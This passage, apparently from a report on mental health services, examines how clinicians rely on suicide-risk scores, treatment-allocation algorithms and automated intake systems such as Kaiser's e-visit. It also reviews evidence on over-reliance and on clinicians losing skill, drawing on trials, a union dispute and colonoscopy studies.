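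Clinicians do not necessarily check more carefully when the patient is real. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart tracings that software had wrongly read as showing an irregular rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary treatment with heart drugs and blood thinners. These clinicians could have checked the software's reading against the tracing, but clinicians given a suicide-risk score have nothing comparable to check it against.

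## What clinicians do with risk scores in working services

Deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice about real patients would be unethical, so studies of working services mostly record whether clinicians act on a tool's ordinary output. The results vary widely. At one American medical centre, clinicians did not act on most suicide alerts, while in English talking therapy services they followed about nine recommendations in ten. Neither figure shows on its own whether clinicians relied on the software too little or too much.

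### Suicide alerts that clinicians pass over

Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, tested two kinds of alert in three neurology clinics at Vanderbilt. The clinics did not screen every patient for suicide risk, although some neurological conditions, such as Huntington's disease, increase it. When a patient checked in, a model used the health record to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate was 2% or more at 596 of 7,732 visits, and the software randomly assigned each of these visits to one of the two alerts.

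The interruptive alert opened a window that the clinician could act on or dismiss. The non-interruptive alert put the words "elevated suicide risk score" in a panel beside the patient's details, and the clinician had to hover over them to open the same window. Clinicians chose to screen the patient at 121 of 289 visits with the interruptive alert (42%) and at 12 of 307 visits with the non-interruptive one (4%).

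Many clinicians may not have noticed the quieter alert, so its result is little evidence of whether they trusted the model. The interruptive alert was hard to miss, yet at 168 visits (58%) clinicians still did not choose to screen. This looks like under-reliance, since the alert recommended only a short assessment.

But there is no evidence that those clinicians were wrong. The model put the patients' average risk at just over 3%, so about 19 of the 561 patients would have been expected to attempt suicide within 30 days. Their records showed no attempts or suicidal thoughts. Screening cannot explain this, because there were also no attempts among patients with the quieter alert, few of whom were screened. The model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics, although the records may have missed attempts treated at other hospitals.

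Even when clinicians chose to screen, they often recorded no assessment. With the interruptive alert, they documented one after 63 of 121 decisions to screen. Those 63 assessments took place in 22% of all visits with this alert, compared with 8% for similar patients a year earlier and 4% with the quieter alert. The quieter alert seems to have been worse than no alert, although the trial counted only assessments that followed a recorded decision to screen, so its figures may omit clinicians who asked about suicide without responding to the alert.

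The trial did not look for omission errors at the other 7,136 visits, where no alert appeared.

Mental health clinicians expect to be much more responsive. For *Machine Learning Algorithms in Suicide Prevention*, Brown, Benhamou and colleagues (2020) recruited 139 of them for an online survey. Of the 68 who completed it, none were psychiatrists, and 88% said that knowing which facts had led to a suicide flag would influence their treatment. The influence depended heavily on the fact, since 94% would change treatment on learning that a patient's suicidal thoughts had increased, but only 31% would do so because of a heart condition.

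This preference partly defeats the purpose of a model. A clinician probably already knows that increased suicidal thoughts are dangerous, and may have heard about them from the patient. The model adds more when it flags a patient based on a combination of less obvious facts, but clinicians say they would be least likely to act on those flags.

Clinicians who act on a flag may still provide poor care. Most respondents (91%) would make a safety plan, which research supports, but 21% would use a "no-suicide contract", in which the patient promises not to attempt suicide. Brown and colleagues warn that these contracts may increase self-harm and that there is no evidence they work.

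Bentley, Zuromski and colleagues (2022), in *Implementing Machine Learning Models for Suicide Risk Prediction in Clinical Practice*, held ten focus groups with 40 clinicians at Massachusetts General Hospital, 24 of them from psychiatry. Most were open to using a suicide risk model, especially to find patients whom ordinary screening misses. But in seven groups, clinicians worried about getting too many alerts or becoming numb to them, and 21 of the 40 thought they already received too many other automated alerts.

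Legal liability came up in all ten groups. Clinicians feared being blamed if they decided not to admit a patient whom the model had rated high-risk and who then attempted suicide. A clinician with this fear might follow a flag she believed was wrong, and her decision would look like trust in the model although she was only protecting herself.

Clinicians' attitudes also depend on the task. *Weighing Costs and Benefits of Delay* (McKenna, Chong and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 57 Australian professionals who work with young people. 58% agreed that AI would be useful in clinical decisions, but 42% thought using it to improve suicide risk assessment was of little or no importance. Like the American survey and focus groups, this survey recorded clinicians' opinions of such tools, which may differ from what they do when patients are waiting.

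### Treatment advice that clinicians follow

The strongest case for algorithmic allocation comes from a trial in four talking therapy services in northern England. These services normally use stepped care, in which most patients start with low-intensity treatment (up to eight half-hour sessions of supported self-help). Those who do not recover can move on to high-intensity treatment (up to 20 one-hour sessions of therapy). The StratCare trial, reported in *Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021), compared stepped care with stratified care, in which an algorithm recommends which treatment each patient should start with.

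The researchers randomly assigned 30 clinicians to the two approaches. All assessed patients by telephone with the same interview and entered the answers into the same software, but only half saw a recommendation. The algorithm estimated each patient's chance of full remission from scores for depression, anxiety, daily functioning and personality traits, along with employment and ethnicity. It classified patients with a poor outlook as "complex" and recommended high-intensity treatment for them. Patients classified as "standard" were to start with low-intensity treatment unless they had a condition, such as post-traumatic stress disorder, for which guidelines recommend high-intensity treatment.

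| | With recommendations | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 368 |
| Decisions that matched the algorithm's | 89.7% | 63.3% |
| Patients who had high-intensity treatment | 56.9% | 29.1% |
| Recovery from depression, all cases | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| Recovery, standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| Recovery, complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |

Recovery here means a patient's PHQ-9 score fell by at least 6 points, to below 10. The table's recovery rates cover only patients who started at 10 or above. Adjusted for how depressed patients were at the start, the odds of recovery were 1.40 times as high with recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.87). Treatment cost about £105 more per patient. The researchers estimate that stratified care has an even chance of being good value if the health service will pay £1,320 for each additional patient who improves, and a 90% chance at £3,050.

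These are good results for a trial in ordinary services, and they concern patients' recovery instead of clinicians' opinions. But the algorithm may have helped mainly by increasing the amount of therapy patients received. Nearly twice as many patients had high-intensity treatment when clinicians saw its recommendations. If the benefit came from matching patients to the right treatment, the complex cases should have gained the most, since the algorithm recommended more intensive care for them. Instead, the difference was statistically significant only for standard cases. Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that the extra therapy might explain the result. To find out, researchers could compare the algorithm with clinicians who are free to send the same share of patients to high-intensity treatment.

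The trial also counted only patients who attended at least one treatment session. High-intensity treatment had longer waiting lists, so the results leave out anyone who gave up before starting it. If a whole service doubled its use of this treatment without hiring more therapists, those lists would grow.

The statistical evidence is also a little fragile. Patients of the same clinician may have similar outcomes, which makes a trial less precise than its number of patients suggests. The researchers tested for this similarity, found no significant effect, and did not adjust for it in the main analysis. With only 30 clinicians, the test could easily have missed a real similarity, and a slightly wider confidence interval would have included no benefit.

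Clinicians departed from the recommendation for only 60 of the 583 patients. In contrast, the family doctors who used a cancer calculator in the vignette experiment rarely changed their decisions. The English assessors may have followed the algorithm more readily because its advice often let them offer a patient more treatment. They had also received an hour's training in how the algorithm worked and how to discuss its recommendations with patients.

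Clinicians who saw recommendations assessed more patients in the same working time. Delgadillo and colleagues explain that clinicians without them sometimes had to consult colleagues or supervisors about which treatment was suitable. The time saved is valuable to a service with a long waiting list. But a consultation also lets a second person notice that a patient does not fit the usual pattern, and a service that drops it loses some clinical judgment even if the assessor thinks as carefully as before.

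The University of Oxford (2026) has since announced good results from an international randomised trial of PETRUSHKA, a tool that helps clinicians and patients choose an antidepressant. The university says the trial is the first to show that a clinical prediction tool is effective in mental health, which seems to overlook StratCare. PETRUSHKA is for people already getting treatment, so its success does not show that an algorithm can decide who should get more care.

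### Predictions about patients whom staff already know

Clinicians may also agree with a tool because its output matches what they already know. *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records* (Garriga, Mas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model developed at a large NHS mental health trust in Birmingham. The model predicts whether a patient with previous crises will have another within 28 days, such as one leading to an emergency assessment or hospital admission. Its AUC was 0.80, compared with 0.74 for a simple set of rules designed to imitate doctors' reasoning.

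For almost six months, four community teams received a fortnightly list of the 25 patients with the highest scores. The 60 clinicians, most of them nurses, completed a form about each patient and another a week later. They recorded disagreement with 65 of 935 predictions (7%), but rated the risk of a crisis as low in 351 of the same cases (38%), which seems inconsistent with agreeing that these patients were among those most at risk.

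The design of the form may explain the contradiction. "Do not agree" was one of five answers to a question about what the clinician would do next. A clinician who thought a score was too high but was already looking after the patient could answer that the team was managing the risk, which was the answer in about two thirds of cases. Some clinicians may also have accepted that a patient ranked near the top of the list but still thought a crisis unlikely.

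In 114 cases (12%), the predictions led clinicians to plan contact with patients who, according to the researchers, would not otherwise have received attention. This is a better sign of added value than the 93% of predictions that drew no recorded disagreement. As with REACH VET, the model often flagged people whom staff were already treating. According to *Estimates of Workload Associated With Suicide Risk Alerts*, the work that alerts create depends on how many of the risks clinicians have already identified, as well as the alert threshold and how the service handles repeat alerts.

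Garriga and colleagues report that clinicians found 64% of the predictions useful. That percentage seems to count answers rather than forms, and clinicians could give more than one answer per form. They called the prediction not useful on 340 of the 856 second forms, so at most about 60% of forms had a favourable answer. Teams also differed greatly, and one found 71% of predictions unhelpful. The researchers could not explain why, but that team had rated 52% of its listed patients as low-risk, more than any other team, so it may have had more stable patients or more confidence in its own judgment.

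The Health Foundation's *Using predictive analysis to prevent mental health crisis* describes the pilot as a success in which clinicians used the tool to prevent a crisis. The published study supports a weaker claim: in 19% of cases, clinicians said a prediction had helped them in "trying to prevent a crisis". The study had no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of these patients would have had a crisis without the prediction. Several of the researchers also worked for Koa Health, the company that developed the model.

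### When the score on the screen was wrong

A software fault in a child-welfare service produced wrong risk scores, which created something close to an experiment. Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In 2016, the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the likelihood of later events such as a child's removal from home. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

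For some time, a fault fed the model wrong values, often zeros for families that had a history. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen.

Hotline workers used the tool. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but the share rose from 58% to 71% among reports whose recalculated score was high enough for the mandatory label. They also used their own judgment. When the screen showed a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. Social workers then offered services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The hotline workers had evidently noticed real danger that the displayed scores understated.

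Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated reports with these scores about as often as reports with correct scores. When the tool wrongly labelled an investigation mandatory, they still investigated 57% of the time, compared with 66% for all reports with that label. So they overrode the label somewhat more often when it was wrong, but the label may still have led to some unnecessary investigations.

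The fault was probably easier to detect than many errors in a suicide model. Workers could still find the correct family history in the county's records, which they had learned to read before the tool existed, and a caller had just told them why a child might be in danger. A mental health clinician seeing an unflagged patient may have neither a complete record nor any prompt to look for risk.

Some of the apparent errors may not have been errors at the time, because De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores later, when information about the adults in a case could have changed. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones. The study is still good evidence that experienced staff can catch a tool's mistakes under favourable conditions, even when an override takes extra effort.

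### Why an agreement rate cannot show over-reliance

Clinicians can agree with a tool without relying on it, so a service can't tell from the agreement rate alone whether they rely on it too much. In StratCare, clinicians who saw the algorithm's recommendations agreed with them 89.7% of the time, but clinicians who never saw them still made the same choice 63.3% of the time. The second group had interviewed the patients and were working from much of the same evidence as the algorithm. Some of their agreement was also chance, as there were only two levels of treatment to choose from.

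Let m be the share of cases in which clinicians would make the same choice as the tool without seeing its advice, and s the share of the remaining cases in which they switch to the tool's choice. If they never switch away from it, then

agreement = m + (1 − m) × s.

With StratCare's figures, s is (0.897 − 0.633) ÷ (1 − 0.633), or about 72%. This suggests that clinicians followed the algorithm in nearly three-quarters of the cases where they would otherwise have chosen differently. The figure is only an estimate, because the two groups of patients were not identical. The calculation requires the second group of clinicians because very different values of m and s can produce the same agreement rate.

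| Would have made the same choice anyway (m) | Switch when they would have chosen differently (s) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 63% | 72% | 90% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |

In the first row, the tool has no influence. In the last, it changes 40 decisions in every 100.

Even the switching rate does not show whether a clinician relies too much on a tool, because switching is a mistake only if her own choice was better. Suppose, with invented figures, that a clinician and a tool initially disagree about 37 patients in 100, and that the tool's choice is better for 25 of them and the clinician's for 12. If she switches to the tool's choice for 26 patients, her agreement rate is 89%. Those 26 could include all 25 for whom the tool's choice is better, in which case she makes the better choice for 36 of the 37. They could also include all 12 for whom her own choice was better, in which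 case she makes the better choice for only 14.

The same problem affects override rates. Allegheny's workers declined to investigate 34% of the reports that the tool had labelled mandatory. They did so more often when the label was wrong, though a manager who saw only the override rate might have blamed stubbornness. De-Arteaga and colleagues also point out that workers could trust a score and still have good reason to decide against it, because they had to consider matters that the score did not cover, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

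To tell whether clinicians are deferring to the tool or agreeing with it because they saw the same evidence, a service has to know what they would have decided without it. It could ask them to record a provisional decision before the software displays its advice, but they might then anchor on that decision and defer less than they normally would. It could instead withhold the advice for a random sample of cases or clinicians, as StratCare did. If that seems unethical, it can run the tool silently for a few months before launch and compare its output with clinicians' ordinary decisions. Walsh and colleagues ran their model this way to check its accuracy before turning on any alerts.

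The service would also need to log exactly what the clinician saw, including when an alert appeared and whether anyone opened it. Otherwise it cannot tell a clinician who rejected a flag from one who never noticed it, as happened with Vanderbilt's quieter alert. It should keep the displayed score and the data behind it, so that staff can recalculate the score if they later find a fault. The form should ask separately whether the clinician agrees with the prediction and what she intends to do, which Birmingham's form did not do. To detect complacency, the service also has to log what clinicians checked, including for patients without a flag.

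Finally, someone has to judge which decisions were right. Suicide is too rare for a single service to learn much from deaths, and a patient who recovers after extra help may have recovered without it. It is more practical to have a second clinician reassess a random sample of patients without seeing the score or the first decision. If the second clinician often reaches the view that the first clinician held before switching to the tool's advice, the service has evidence of over-reliance. The second clinician can also be wrong, but the tool has not influenced that assessment.

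## Intake systems that direct patients before a clinician sees them

Comparing clinicians' decisions with a tool's advice works only if a clinician made a decision. When an online form or phone script routes patients directly, no clinician can notice a mistake until the first appointment, and some patients never have one.

### From an online questionnaire to a referral

Kaiser Permanente has offered its Northern California members an "e-visit" for anxiety and depression since late 2023. Kaiser has said little about how the tool works, so the most detailed description comes from an opponent, the National Union of Healthcare Workers (NUHW), which represents about 2,400 of Kaiser's mental health workers in the region. The union's complaint to state and federal regulators (NUHW, 2026) includes screenshots of four runs through the tool.

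To start an e-visit, a patient logs in to Kaiser's website and picks "Anxiety and Depression" from a list of symptoms that also includes "Acne". On the first page, Kaiser explains that the e-visit is only for non-urgent concerns. It asks patients to call 911 or go to a hospital in an emergency, and to phone their local mental health clinic if they have thoughts of harming themselves, extreme changes in mood or psychotic symptoms. Patients then confirm that they live in the region and are not already seeing a therapist or psychiatrist.

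After the opening instructions, patients answer up to 15 questions, seven from the GAD-7, a standard anxiety questionnaire, and eight from the PHQ-9. The form omits the last PHQ-9 question, which is about thoughts of death or self-harm. A patient with such thoughts has to recognise that the opening instructions apply to him, leave the form and make a phone call. Restoring the question would identify some patients who skimmed the first page and would have answered honestly, although many people who later die by suicide answer "no" to it.

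The union reports these results:

| Depression score (out of 24) | Anxiety score (out of 21) | Options offered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Stress management support, self-care apps, classes, or contacting the local clinic |
| 7 | 7 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 14 | 13 | Virtual therapy with Meru Health |
| 24 | 21 | Virtual therapy with Two Chairs, or therapy with Kaiser |

In the run with the lowest scores, the form ended after four questions, so the patient could not report trouble with sleep, appetite or concentration. In the run with the highest scores, the patient gave the worst possible answer to all 15 questions. The options that followed were ordinary therapy bookings, with no indication of how soon the first appointment would be. A triage clinician who heard the same answers would very probably have asked about suicide and considered an appointment within 48 hours.

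The intake system directed patients with mild and moderate symptoms to the same programme, Meru Health. *Mental health workers say algorithmic triage is hurting patients* (Romeo, 2026) describes it as 12 weeks of short videos and activities, with up to four sessions with a licensed therapist. That may be enough for someone with a depression score of 7, but some people with a score of 14, one point below the usual cutoff for "moderately severe" depression, will need more.

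Four runs cannot show where Kaiser set its thresholds. They also look like tests, with answers chosen to fall in different severity bands, so they show what the tool recommends but not what happened to any patient.

Timestamps on the union's screenshots show recommendations appearing within seconds, too quickly for anyone to have read the answers first. Kaiser has written that a health professional reviews e-visit answers and that members get a reply within four hours, according to CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients*. But Kaiser was describing e-visits in general, which cover about 30 health concerns.

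The answers go into the patient's medical record, so a clinician could also review them later and phone anyone whose referral looks wrong. The union has seen no evidence that this happens. If it does not, the next chance to catch a wrong referral is the first appointment, which the union says may be two weeks away. Patients who chose an app or a class may not have an appointment.

### From triage clinicians to scripted calls

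In January 2024, Kaiser moved its phone triage from licensed therapists to operators who need only a high school diploma. Therapists new to the job had spent four weeks watching an experienced colleague and needed about a year to become fully competent, according to NUHW (2025), an earlier union complaint that includes whistleblowers' photographs of Kaiser's scripts. The union says the operators' calls usually last less than three minutes, compared with 10 to 15 when therapists took them.

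Operators ask between one and four questions, depending on the answers. If a caller reports thoughts of hurting themselves or someone else, the operator transfers the call to a licensed clinician. Other callers get an intake appointment, a class or a referral to an outside company. Since April 2025, operators have also booked urgent appointments. Kaiser materials quoted by the union refer to "built-in logic and algorithm" that identifies a caller's level of distress. The call may therefore involve little more clinical judgment than the online form, even though a person conducts it.

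Transferring callers at risk is a sensible safeguard, but its reliability depends on how the screening question is worded. The adult script asks about thoughts of hurting oneself or others "currently or in the last 5 days". In early 2025, a woman phoned about a week after attempting suicide. She answered "no", according to the union, and the operator booked an intake appointment for more than a week later. Within minutes of meeting her, the therapist arranged an involuntary hold, and a hospital admitted her the same day.

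The question was about recent thoughts, not past attempts, so the woman's answer may have been true. A triage clinician would normally have asked about past self-harm too, though she might have denied it. A gap in a script affects every caller, rather than the one patient affected when a clinician forgets a question, but Kaiser could also close the gap for every caller by changing a sentence.

As operators took over, Kaiser needed fewer triage clinicians. One therapist told NPR that the triage team at Kaiser's Walnut Creek centre had shrunk from nine people to three. Another, who had done triage since 2019, said that Kaiser moved her to other duties in May 2025. The union says that patients who walk into a clinic without an appointment still see a licensed clinician, and argues that this shows Kaiser knows the phone system is inadequate.

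There is a reasonable case for the change, since therapists who are not answering phones can treat patients. If a hypothetical 1,000 people call in a week, triage at 10 to 15 minutes each takes 167 to 250 hours of therapists' time. But each caller sent to the wrong one-hour intake appointment wastes an hour of a therapist's time. The saving would disappear if the new system sent an extra 17% to 25% of callers to the wrong appointment, even without counting harm to patients. The true figure is probably lower, but Kaiser has not published one.

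### A federal settlement over questionnaire scores

In February 2026, Kaiser settled federal investigations into its mental health coverage in California. The US Department of Labor had alleged that Kaiser had too few mental health providers and used patients' questionnaire answers to improperly keep them from getting care. Kaiser agreed to pay at least $28,323,219 to members who had paid for care outside its network, and a $2,832,321 penalty to the government.

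The score was a "behavioral health index", which combines answers about well-being, depression, anxiety and daily functioning. Patients answered the questions at intake, before therapy visits, or both. In the US Department of Labor's *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2026), Kaiser acknowledged that for at least part of the period it did not monitor providers adequately, so they "may have been permitted" to use the index to decide how much care a patient needed. This acknowledgment is not an admission that anyone lost care because of a score.

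Kaiser also promised that treating clinicians would make all decisions about the level and length of care, and that it would not let providers use the index as the "sole determinant" of either. It must send the department quarterly reports for two years.

A Kaiser spokesperson told Romeo that the matter did not involve AI. This may well be true, but it does not answer the allegation that scores kept patients from care.

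The settlement is weak evidence about the e-visit. Kaiser handed over documents for the investigations between October 2022 and October 2023, so the documents probably concerned earlier practices. The restriction on scores also mentions only the index. Kaiser's broader promise about treating clinicians is harder to reconcile with a referral that appears in seconds, although a new patient does not yet have a treating clinician.

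### The complaints, the strike and the state investigation

The union complained to the state about Kaiser's phone triage in Southern California on 8 April 2025 and about the Northern California system on 17 July. Accounts differ on which month the union first complained because they refer to different complaints.

NUHW accuses Kaiser of breaking state law, but concedes in its release about the April complaint, *Therapists say system routinely results in patients at risk of suicide not getting immediate and appropriate care* (2025), that state authorities had not directly cited Kaiser for using clerical staff or algorithms in triage. In February 2025, California's Department of Managed Health Care, which regulates health plans, had found that Kaiser did not supervise suicide risk screening well enough. The union later claimed that the e-visit was the "precise violation" the department had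 found, which overstates a finding about supervision.

The workers' contract expired in September 2025. KFF Health News' *Kaiser Mental Health Therapists Vote To Strike Just As Nurses Are Returning* reports that 92% of participating members voted to strike. The workers walked out for 24 hours on 18 March 2026, partly over the loss of triage by licensed staff.

Kaiser and the union each blame the other for failing to agree on AI. Kaiser managers told staff in a June message, *Kaiser Permanente and NUHW move to mediation* (Sims and Smith, 2026), that the union had rejected a proposal addressing its concerns. The union says Kaiser will not accept wording that AI is meant to assist staff, not replace them. According to KQED, the union also says Kaiser wants to make therapists easier to lay off.

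The union filed its complaint about the e-visit on 20 July 2026. The state regulator confirmed that it was investigating but said the details were confidential. It also told CalMatters that no union had previously filed a complaint against a health plan over the supposed use of algorithms and AI in mental health care. Kaiser did not attend a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing on its services that month.

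Mediation was due from 11 to 14 August (Sims and Smith, *NUHW bargaining next steps*, 2026), but it did not produce a contract. At the start of September, the two sides had not yet scheduled their next session (KALW, *SF Supervisors push back on Kaiser’s use of AI in mental health care*, 2026). In a resolution that week, San Francisco's supervisors criticised three of Kaiser's contract proposals, including one that would allow more referrals to AI-based therapy platforms. The regulator appears to have announced no result since then.

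### Kaiser's denials

Kaiser rejects the union's description of the e-visit. In a statement to Becker's Hospital Review, it said the tool does not use AI to diagnose patients, make clinical decisions or determine whether care is medically necessary, and that licensed professionals still make the clinical decisions. It called the e-visit an additional path to care and said every screen shows a phone number for reaching a live person. It also said therapists and union representatives had contributed to the design.

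Kaiser also told Romeo that licensed clinicians make assessment, triage and treatment decisions and that its technology supports their judgment. It says members now wait an average of six days for a non-urgent appointment and get urgent ones within 48 hours, and that it has invested over $2 billion in mental health care since 2020.

The denial about AI could be accurate without settling the dispute. A fixed rule that adds up 15 answers would not normally count as AI, but it can still send a patient to an app without a clinician's involvement. The union's president made much the same point to Becker's Hospital Review. The claim that licensed clinicians make triage decisions is harder to reconcile with the screenshots, unless Kaiser does not consider the e-visit's recommendation a triage decision. Kaiser may argue that patients choose whether to book.

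The phone number is a better safeguard, but its value depends on who answers. In the workflow the union published in 2025, calls to local clinics go to the operators who follow a script. If that is still the case, a patient who leaves the e-visit because of suicidal thoughts will first speak to someone without a clinical licence, who should then transfer the call.

Therapists may have improved the questions by helping to design the form, but that doesn't let them notice when a particular patient's answers are inconsistent. The six-day average wait is impressive for a service of this size, but a quick appointment with the wrong person still improves it.

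Kaiser also points to its 2025 agreement on AI with a different group of unions, representing 62,000 workers. According to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal*, it was the first comprehensive deal by a major American healthcare employer to give workers a say at every stage of decisions about AI. Kaiser says it has offered the mental health workers a similar joint committee.

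### Placements at Rogers Behavioral Health

Rogers Behavioral Health, a Wisconsin-based provider of mental health and addiction treatment, uses AI at intake. It announced a partnership with Limbic in late 2024. A case study Limbic published in August 2025 describes an intake chatbot, a voice agent and "real-time routing and prioritization".

Workers told Romeo that patients have since arrived in the wrong programmes more often. Erin Quinlan, a behavioural specialist in Madison, described a patient at very severe risk of suicide who needed a hospital bed but was placed in intensive outpatient treatment, the lowest level of care in her building. Her group classes usually have at least eight people, and she estimated that at least one typically should not be there. Kate Zolandz, a former therapist at another Rogers site, said the new intake process seemed to miss past aggressive behaviour, so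 staff had to deal with unexpected crises.

Rogers replied that only its licensed clinicians make admission, placement and treatment decisions. It said the tool gathers information from patients in line with privacy law and gives staff more time for care. Limbic did not respond to Romeo.

If Rogers is right, its clinicians still take part in the decision, but they may be working from information that someone else's software collected. A clinician who reads an intake summary with no mention of violence may not realise that nobody asked about it. The problem would then be that clinicians checked too little, or had too little to check, rather than that they were left out. The placements may also have gone wrong for other reasons, such as a shortage of beds, and workers may have blamed the most visible change.

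### How far the workers' accounts can be trusted

The workers are in a dispute with their employers, and those at Kaiser could lose their jobs to the systems they criticise. The Rogers workers at Zolandz's old site voted 54 to 4 to join the same union in April 2026, and Rogers has not agreed to negotiate. Romeo wrote his article for Capital & Main, a news organisation which discloses that the union helps fund it. These interests do not make the accounts false, but neither the accounts nor the employers' replies include data on what happened to patients.

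The union's evidence is strongest on how the systems work. Its scripts and screenshots support the conclusion that many patients get a referral before a licensed clinician has considered their case. If the material were fake or out of date, Kaiser could easily have shown this, but Kaiser does not claim either in its published replies.

The evidence that patients are worse off is much weaker. By July 2025, therapists had reported over 70 examples of bad results in about 28 weeks. The union says thousands of patients go through the system each week. Even at 2,000 a week, that is about one reported example for every 800 patients. The true rate could be far higher, because therapists see and report only some of the errors. But triage clinicians also made errors, and nobody seems to have counted them.

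The therapists also see an unrepresentative group of patients. One of the three remaining triage clinicians at Walnut Creek said that up to a third of her calls on a typical day are with people who have struggled to get appropriate care. Operators and the e-visit now handle many of the simpler cases, and patients who quickly got what they needed from an app have no reason to call her. Frustrated patients would therefore probably make up a larger share of her calls even if their total number had not changed.

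Kaiser could settle the question here too with a blind reassessment of a random sample of patients. Licensed clinicians would phone them soon after their e-visit or scripted call, and Kaiser could report how often the clinicians would have chosen more urgent care. It has the staff and records to do this without waiting for the regulator.

### Studies of Limbic's assistant in England

The published research on Limbic's intake assistant is far larger and more favourable. Rollwage and colleagues (2023), in *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency Within Psychotherapy Services*, studied 64,862 patients at nine NHS Talking Therapies services. They reported that the assistant reduced the time clinicians spent on assessments, and that patients who used it had shorter waits, dropped out less often, and were more likely to be placed in suitable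 treatment and to recover.

Habicht and colleagues (2024), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with a personalized self-referral chatbot*, studied who refers themselves, using data on 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% at services that introduced the chatbot and by 6% at comparison services. They rose by 29% among people from ethnic minorities and by 179% among non-binary people, though the latter increase may reflect a small starting number.

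Limbic employees wrote most of both papers, and the company's founder is an author of each. Both studies were observational. Patients who choose to talk to a chatbot may differ from those who do not, and services that adopt one may also be making other improvements. The results are encouraging, but an independent randomised trial would be much more convincing.

The findings on access matter because human triage can also be unfair. *Can Digital Tools Fix Bias in Mental Health Triage?* (Rush, 2026) reports a study of over 74,000 children's visits to emergency departments, in which staff were more likely to underestimate the urgency of Black and Hispanic children's needs. Software at least gives everyone the same questions, but it can also repeat old inequalities. For example, if developers treat past use of services as a measure of need, people who could never get care will appear not to need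 it.

In the English studies, the assistant collected information before a clinician assessed the patient, and Rollwage and colleagues attributed much of the benefit to clinicians having that information in advance. The studies therefore do not show that a service can do without triage clinicians. Kaiser told NPR in spring 2026 that it was evaluating Limbic's tools but not using them. It could expect similar results from adopting them only if a clinician still assessed each patient afterwards.

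## Effects on clinicians' skills and on the data over time

A tool's effects may build up over years, even where a clinician still assesses every patient. Clinicians who assess patients only after reading a score get less practice at working without one, and trainees may never learn how. The records also change, because a service's response to a prediction affects both the patient's outcome and what staff write down.

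### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four Polish centres that in late 2021 introduced AI software to mark possible growths on the screen. The software was then active on some days and off on others. The researchers compared procedures done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced, excluding each centre's first 100 procedures after the change.

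The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and alarm symptoms.

But the patients may have changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment did not capture. Even with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than they had found unaided a few months earlier. The figures fit a change in patients, but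 they also fit Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance it had already weakened.

The fall was also largest at the centre that started with the highest detection rate (39.7%), as one would expect if that rate had been high partly by luck. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they do most of the inspecting. Doctors who rush the withdrawal find fewer adenomas even if they have lost no skill.

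In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may move their attention to parts of the job that the software does not do. They consider this harmless as long as doctors keep enough skill to manage when the software is missing or wrong. In a reply printed with the letter, the Polish team described its study as generating hypotheses rather than settling the question.

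### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

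| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one. The trial also had no comparison group, and the doctors may have improved with practice in the meantime. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises a three-year Japanese study of 53 doctors that has the same problem. In that study, doctors with high detection rates continued to improve at unaided procedures, while those with low rates did not change significantly.

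The Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have got used to waiting for its markers, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once the AI is gone, which would make it closer to complacency than to lost skill. This is only slightly reassuring for triage, because a mental health service will probably keep its tool. Its clinicians would then be in the Polish doctors' position, using a score most days and having to cope when it is wrong.

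### Whether mental health clinicians lose skill

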